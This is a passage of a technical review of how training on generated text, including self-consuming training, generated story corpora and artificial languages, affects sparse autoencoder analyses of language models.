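Some measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of trained models, as expected if latents in those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Models should still be compared on the same evaluation text, because text with fewer distinct words would by itself reduce the spread.

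Subtracting the score of an untrained baseline helps with other measures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* subtracts this score when matching latents to labelled concepts, because larger dictionaries score higher by chance. For language models, the baselines should include both a random model and an untrained SAE, since each detects different errors.

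A fixed list of labelled concepts can also help distinguish the model's failures from the SAE's. If a linear probe detects a concept in the activations but no single latent matches it, the SAE has missed the concept or split it across several latents. If the probe fails too, the model probably does not represent the concept linearly. A successful probe should be compared with the same kind of probe on the random model, where it could be detecting only the word itself.

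Sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few latents predict a concept, is useful here but does not measure how stable the whole dictionary is. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, probing with a single latent was about as accurate after 5 million tokens as after 500 million, even though few of the latents matched.

If removing a latent's contribution changes the model's predictions in the expected way, the model is probably using that direction. Researchers ran another kind of intervention on the refusal latents, testing whether those latents could steer the model. A random model can pass a labelling test but not an intervention test, because it has no useful predictions to change.

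None of these measures detects the loss of rare features if the test concepts are all common. The test concepts should therefore come from human text and span several frequency bands, with a separate score for each band.

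## Experiments on models trained on generated text

The cleanest test of these predictions would be to train two models from scratch, one on human text and one on generated text, and study both with matched SAEs. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. In the closest experiment, researchers further trained existing models on their own output and checked how well SAEs still described them. Others have trained small models entirely on generated stories or artificial languages, but without a matched model trained on human text.

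### Training a model on its own output

Gupte and colleagues trained two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, on their own output for five generations. In each generation, the model produced about 5.1 million tokens and was then trained on them once, with no human text mixed in. Every sample started from an empty prompt, so the subjects also came from the model. The temperature was 1, with no top-p or top-k limit, so decoding did not exclude low-probability tokens.

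Further training changes a model regardless of the text, so Gupte and colleagues also gave each model a control lineage. The control started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps with the same settings, but on real text, using a fresh slice of the Pile, a large public text collection, in each generation. They compared the two lineages at the same generation.

Gupte and colleagues first applied SAEs trained on the starting models, unchanged, to every later generation to measure how far the activations had moved from what the SAEs learned. They also fine-tuned a copy of the original SAE on each later model to test whether an adapted dictionary could still describe it. For Pythia, they studied layer 8 of 12, using three SAE designs and dictionaries of 4,096 to 65,536 latents. For Gemma, they used one design with 16,384 latents at an early, a middle and a late layer.

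All the reconstruction tests used the same collection of web text, so neither lineage could score better just because its own output was easier to reconstruct.

#### Reconstruction

The models got worse at predicting human text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on unseen text from the Pile was 2.13 times its control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's.

The perplexity of Pythia's control also rose, from 23.2 to about 30, and then levelled off, although the control trained only on real text. Restarting training on a finished model evidently does some harm by itself. Without the control, a reader would blame generated text for all of the roughly 2.8-fold increase in perplexity in the self-consuming lineage.

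On Pythia, the frozen SAEs fell further behind the control with each generation in reconstruction error, explained variance and L0, for every design and dictionary size. The largest dictionary degraded most. On Gemma, the early layer hardly changed, the middle layer developed a moderate gap, and the late layer developed a large gap that kept growing.

Fine-tuning the SAEs closed most of the gap in error and explained variance for both models, even at Gemma's late layer. Part of the L0 gap remained, mainly for one design on Pythia.

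The L0 gap is not evidence that more features were active, because L0 counts latents, and a latent fires whenever its reading passes a threshold. Gupte and colleagues describe a simple model in which activations grow larger in every direction without rotating, so more readings pass the threshold. For example, if a reading follows a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations from the average, the reading passes it on 4.6 percent of tokens. If the standard deviation then grows by half and the threshold stays fixed, the reading passes it on 18 percent, although the model represents the same features.

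#### Probes on a few latents

Gupte and colleagues also tested whether individual latents stayed useful. They used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography, the language of a passage or the topic of a news story. For each task, they trained a probe on the one, two or five latents whose activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and another on all the latents.

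On Pythia, probes that used only a few latents declined over the generations, and single-latent probes declined the most. Fine-tuning the SAE did not fix this. Probes that used all the latents declined little or not at all, with or without fine-tuning. The full set of latents still contained the information, but no small group of them captured it as well as before.

In Gemma, by contrast, the clearest loss was at the middle layer, and fine-tuning removed much of it. At the late layer, where reconstruction had worsened most, the probe results varied without a trend. Activations can therefore change a lot without making single latents less useful, at least on these tasks.

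### Why fine-tuning restores reconstruction

Gupte and colleagues explain the recovery with a simplified autoencoder without a ReLU or sparsity penalty. It keeps k perpendicular directions and discards the rest of the activation. The best directions to keep are those along which the activations vary most, as in principal component analysis.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the autoencoder keeps only the first axis. Its error is 1. If further training rotates the whole pattern by 30 degrees, the error rises to 1.75, while an autoencoder adapted to the rotated pattern would have an error of 1. Gupte and colleagues call the extra 0.75 the staleness penalty. If both variances had doubled without any rotation, the old direction would still be the best, and the penalty would be zero.

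Write S for the staleness penalty in each lineage and D for the difference in error between the self-consuming lineage and its control. Then

D_frozen − D_adapted = S_synthetic − S_real

Adapting the autoencoder removes the part of the gap caused by outdated directions, so any remaining gap means the new activations are themselves harder to reconstruct. For real SAEs, little of the gap in explained variance or squared error remained, so outdated dictionaries seem to have caused most of it.

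If self-consuming training had reduced the number of dimensions the activations occupy, a fine-tuned SAE should have reconstructed them more accurately than the control's activations, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against such a reduction, because an SAE with thousands of latents may reconstruct both equally well, and a small loss of dimensions would be easy to miss.

### Why good reconstruction can leave latents less useful

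The same simplified autoencoder shows how reconstruction can recover while single latents do not. Let the columns of W be the k perpendicular directions that the autoencoder keeps. If Q is any rotation within the space they span, the rotated directions are W′ = WQ, and

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The matrix WWᵀ turns an activation into its reconstruction, so both sets of directions reconstruct every activation identically. But the latent values differ, and information that was in one latent can be spread over several.

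Gupte and colleagues give an example with two latents, z₁ and z₂, in which z₁ carries all the information about some property. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

For example, let z₁ be 1 for French texts and −1 for others, and let z₂ be 1 or −1 at random. Before the rotation, z₁ alone identifies French texts perfectly. Afterwards, z₁′ is √2 when both old latents were 1, −√2 when both were −1, and 0 in the other half of cases. A probe on z₁′ does no better than chance when z₁′ is 0, so its accuracy is 75 percent. A probe on both new latents can compute (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2, which equals z₁, so its accuracy is 100 percent.

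This matches the results on Pythia, where probes on all the latents recovered and probes on a few did not, but it does not show that a rotation occurred. A real SAE is also less free to rotate than the simplified one. If only z₁ is active, with a value of 1, the rotated latents are 0.71 and −0.71. An SAE with a ReLU cannot produce the negative value, and the sum of the absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, which a sparsity penalty would discourage. Gupte and colleagues claim only that good reconstruction does not guarantee useful latents.

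The Pythia result has at least two other possible explanations. The model itself may have come to spread each concept over more directions, or the SAE may still have been partly fitted to the old activations, because fine-tuning started from the original dictionary each time. Training new SAEs from scratch on every generation would help distinguish these explanations, but it would add the random differences between SAEs that appear even when nothing else changes.

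None of the three explanations requires more superposition. Latents can become polysemantic while their directions stay perpendicular, as with the rotated neurons described earlier.

### Tests that remove latents

A probe shows that a latent correlates with a concept. Two further tests remove latents and measure what changes, with more mixed results.

In the first, a probe learns to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always match, for example male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The researcher sets the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and tests the probe on biographies with every combination of profession and gender. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the biased probe and a fairly trained one that this closes. If the biased probe is 60 percent accurate, the fairly trained one is 90 percent accurate,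 and removing the latents raises the biased probe to 75 percent, the score is 0.5.

The second test uses probes for several classes, such as news topics. Removing the latents for one topic should lower the accuracy of the probe for that topic without affecting the others. If accuracy falls by 20 points for that topic and by an average of 5 points for the rest, the score is 15 points.

On Pythia, the self-consuming lineage scored worse than the control on the gender-type test at most settings by the fifth generation, and fine-tuning did not consistently help. On the topic-type test, the differences were near zero or changed sign. Results on Gemma were similar. The self-consuming lineage fell behind the control on the gender-type test in later generations, with larger gaps at deeper layers, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not reliably close it. The topic-type test again showed no clear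 pattern.

If self-consuming training made latents worse in general, both tests would probably have detected it. The first test depends more on finding every latent that carries an unwanted signal, so it may be more sensitive to information spreading out. This explanation would fit the Pythia probe results, but it is a guess.

### How much the experiment can tell

The experiment is good evidence that an SAE can become outdated when a model trains on its own output, and that reconstruction scores can recover before individual latents do. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would learn from a synthetic corpus.

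#### A small amount of text, late in training

The five generations add up to about 26 million tokens. Pythia models were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens and Gemma-2-2B on about 2 trillion, so this is less than a ten-thousandth of either total. Nearly everything the models represent came from their original training. Self-consuming training could shift those features or change how strongly they activate, but these experiments cannot show which features would have formed if the models had seen only generated text.

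A feature can persist even if a few million tokens leave it out. In the control lineage, an item that occurs once in 10 million tokens of the Pile has about a 60 percent chance of being absent from any one slice of 5.1 million tokens. Both lineages therefore lacked most rare items most of the time. The comparison holds this scarcity roughly constant, although it is one of the main things a synthetic corpus might change.

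The 35 probe tasks would not detect the loss of rare features, because they cover news topics, major languages and common professions, which are well represented in almost any large corpus.

#### Narrower text or just worse text

Gupte and colleagues did not measure the variety of the generated text. The sampling settings did not restrict it, and small models sampled this way often write incoherent prose. A model trained on such text learns its own mistakes, and this would raise perplexity on real text even if no word or topic became rarer. Learning these mistakes could also have shifted the activations.

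The choice of control may also explain part of the effect, because Pythia was pretrained on the Pile and the control lineage was trained on more of the same kind of text. Any other text, even human text, might have moved the activations further. Training a third lineage on human-written news, for example, would show how much of the effect is specific to generated text. A fourth, trained on human text limited to the same range of words and topics as the generated text, would come closer to isolating the effect of diversity.

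The paper also does not state which text supplied the activations for fine-tuning the SAEs. If the activations came from each lineage's own training text, the fine-tuned results reflect changes in both the model and the SAE's data, which the two-by-two design described earlier would separate. The frozen results do not have this problem because both lineages used the same SAE.

#### One run per lineage

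Each lineage has a single training seed. The error bars come from three repeats of the SAE fine-tuning, so they don't cover differences between training runs of the model. The steady worsening over five generations is less convincing than five independent results would be, because each generation starts from the one before, and a lineage that happened to go wrong early would stay wrong.

The gap between Pythia and Gemma is also hard to interpret. Gupte and colleagues trained Gemma with lower-precision numbers, which can round very small weight changes to zero, and they warn against comparing the sizes of the effects. Gemma's milder results are therefore poor evidence that larger models resist the damage.

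Gupte and colleagues suggest that Gemma's late layer drifted most because deeper layers represent meaning, which generated text might distort more than grammar and spelling. If true, this would be important because interpretability researchers often care most about those layers. But each layer builds on the output of earlier ones, so small changes could add up with depth even if generated text affected every kind of feature equally. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

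### Two collections of generated stories

Small models take little compute to train from scratch, and interpretability researchers often train them on TinyStories, a corpus of children's stories that Eldan and Li generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. The stories use simple words, contain little factual knowledge and are very repetitive. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that 59 percent of the stories contain the phrase "once upon a time".

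Finke and colleagues built SimpleStories as a more varied replacement, with about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. They generated the stories with GPT-4o-mini, using prompts that combined a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric writing) and a narrative device (inner monologue). Some prompts also specified a point of grammar or an imagined author. To keep stories from starting the same way, the researchers specified the initial letter and part of speech of the first word in each prompt's story.

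This worked well on most measures. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5 percent of stories, although the stories are about 28 percent longer on average than those in TinyStories, which gives any phrase more chances to appear. Templates, counted as the 100 most frequent sequences of six parts of speech, occur 0.016 times per word in SimpleStories and 0.026 times per word in TinyStories.

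The template comparison lists a single pattern, as in "a little girl named Lily.", for 100 percent of TinyStories. That figure looks wrong because closely related patterns appear in only about 30 percent, so the claim that every story in the corpus contains a template needs checking. The phrase counts don't depend on this claim.

#### What two small models learned

Finke and colleagues trained a single-layer model with 8 million parameters on each of the two corpora. The models had bilinear layers, which multiply two linear transformations of the input, whereas most networks apply a function such as ReLU. This lets researchers calculate from the weights alone how strongly each token pushes the model towards each possible next token. The calculation ignores attention, so it covers only the influence of the current token.

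The result is a table with about 10 million entries, most of them small. Finke and colleagues sorted the 10,000 largest into groups. In both models, many of these entries joined pieces of one word, such as "creat" and "ions". The TinyStories model had more entries that linked whole words. Its strongest entry linked the start of a story to "once", and the link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. Between 6 and 10 percent of its largest entries involved stray characters from encoding errors in the corpus. In the SimpleStories model, links between whole words were spread more evenly through the ranking, and few were near the top.

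Finke and colleagues conclude that the diversity of a corpus has a tangible effect on a model's weights. Their models support this for stock phrases. This effect is unsurprising, since a model that predicts the next word has to learn that "upon" follows "once" when more than half of its training stories contain "once upon".

The comparison does not show which model stored more features or how much the feature directions overlapped. The table has a large entry for "once upon" but doesn't show whether storing it displaced anything else. The corpora also differ in length, reading level, generator and number of encoding errors, so variety is not the only possible cause of the other differences in the results.

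Both corpora are also generated. SimpleStories is more varied, but the comparison included no human-written children's stories. The experiment can show that better prompts change what a model learns from generated text, but not how close this is to what it would learn from human text.

#### Abstract features in models trained on stories

Generated stories can teach a model more than stock phrases, whether or not the stories are repetitive. Finke and colleagues trained probes to recover each story's theme, topic, style and narrative device from the activations of their SimpleStories models. In the larger models, the probes did much worse in the earliest layers than in later ones, as expected if the models compute these properties from many words. On a copy of the largest model with random weights, the probes reached only about 40 percent of their accuracy on the trained model.

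TinyStories has no such labels, so nobody can run the same test on it. A difference in these probes would be more informative about abstract features than the table of word pairs is.

Other researchers have studied TinyStories models without comparing them to models trained on another corpus. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared three SAE designs on a four-layer model, with about 100 latents active per token. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model of width 256 whose neurons respond to surface grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions. The paper attributes the lack of neurons for world knowledge and abstract reasoning to the model's small size.

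The corpus could explain it just as well, because a model of any size would have trouble learning features for chemistry or history from stories written for three-year-olds. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train the same small model on encyclopedia text and check whether such neurons appear.

### Artificial languages

Artificial languages offer more control than stories because a researcher can write down every rule. In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) trained models with 8 million parameters on three languages made of brackets. Each language had 250 types of opening bracket, each with a matching closing bracket.

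- In the nested language, brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, as in ordinary mathematics.
- In the flat language, any open bracket can close next.
- The shuffled language works like the flat one, except that each run of 16 tokens uses only eight neighbouring bracket types.

Budnikov and Yamshchikov then fine-tuned the models on English and examined their embeddings, the 256-dimensional vectors that represent individual tokens. To see how many dimensions the embeddings used, they computed singular values, which measure how much the embeddings vary along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If all the embeddings lay in a plane, only two singular values would be above zero.

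Before the English training, two axes held most of the interesting information about brackets. One separated opening from closing brackets, and the other ordered the bracket types by number. Training on English added more varied information, but a few dimensions still dominated. The singular values fell fastest for the nested language and more slowly for the flat one. In the tail, the singular values for the shuffled language were most like those of a model trained on English from the start.

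All three languages have the same number of token types, so vocabulary size cannot explain the difference. The languages differ in their rules for which tokens occur together. Limiting each run to eight types makes brackets more strongly correlated, yet the embeddings then used more dimensions. The model probably used the extra dimensions to represent which of roughly 31 groups of brackets the current run belongs to, a distinction the rule introduced. Templates in generated prose could similarly make some features more correlated while adding a feature for the template itself.

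Singular values measure how evenly a model uses its dimensions, but not how many features share them. For example, in 256 dimensions, 256 features at right angles and 10,000 features in random directions both give nearly equal singular values, but only the second set is in superposition.

The difference did not show up in simple properties of English words, either. Linear probes for properties such as part of speech averaged 0.70 for the nested language and 0.68 for each of the other two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect for nearly all properties. The model trained only on English scored 0.84. Budnikov and Yamshchikov suggest that the extra dimensions might serve more complex features, but did not test this.

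These bracket languages are very different from generated prose. They have no meaning or facts, and they have no tail of rare words because every bracket type is about equally common. For the probes, the researchers retrained only the embeddings on English and kept the rest of the bracket-trained network fixed, so the embeddings had to suit layers that had learned to process brackets, whatever the English text contained. The English text was TinyStories, which is itself generated, so even the reference model had learned from generated text.

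Another artificial-language experiment suggests that early training on narrow data can have a lasting effect on a model's representations. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), some models trained first on one part of an artificial grammar and then on all of it, while others trained on the whole grammar throughout. The attention layers of the first group ended up more alike across random seeds, even on sequences from the full grammar, on which that group had trained for less time. However, greater similarity between runs does not indicate whether the models store more features or fewer.

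### SAEs for models with generated pretraining data

Researchers have trained SAEs on several larger models that had been trained partly on generated text. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known examples, and Phi-3 Mini has public SAEs. One set, *Sparse Autoencoders for Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, covers three layers with 49,152 latents each. *AdaptiveK* (2025) tests SAE designs on models from five families, including a Phi model.

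Comparing Phi's SAEs with those for Pythia or Llama would not isolate the effect of generated text, because the models also differ in size, architecture, tokenizer, filtering of web text and later training. Any of these could change explained variance or the number of live latents.

The post *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a slightly different test, in which researchers trained SAEs for Phi-3 Mini on two instruction datasets and on text that Phi had written itself. The SAEs trained on synthetic text performed well on other datasets, although the researchers worried that this text repeated tokens more often than natural text does. This is some evidence that generated text can be used to train an SAE. The test doesn't show how generated text affected Phi itself, because all the SAEs were trained for the same model.

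SmolLM2-135M, a small open model from Hugging Face, also has SAEs, including EleutherAI's *sae-SmolLM2-135M-64x* and the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*. The suite covers all 30 layers, with an average explained variance of 94.9 percent and no dead latents. These are good results, but there is no otherwise identical model trained without generated text, so we can't tell from them whether such text made the activations easier or harder to reconstruct.

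Nobody seems to have tracked the rank or intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations (roughly, how many independent directions they vary along) during model collapse either, though this doesn't require an SAE. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of two generated sources, a set of children's stories and a second version written by a smaller model, and examined how well the models predicted text. Gupte and colleagues frame their theory in terms of how activations vary along different directions, so their saved models would be convenient to measure first.

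A model trained entirely on SYNTH would be the most extreme case to study. One such model, Baguettotron, has public weights and training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index, so anyone could train SAEs on it, but no one appears to have published such a study. Training a matching model on human text would be harder because the index found no training code or information on the training settings. A researcher who wanted a matched pair would probably have to train both models.
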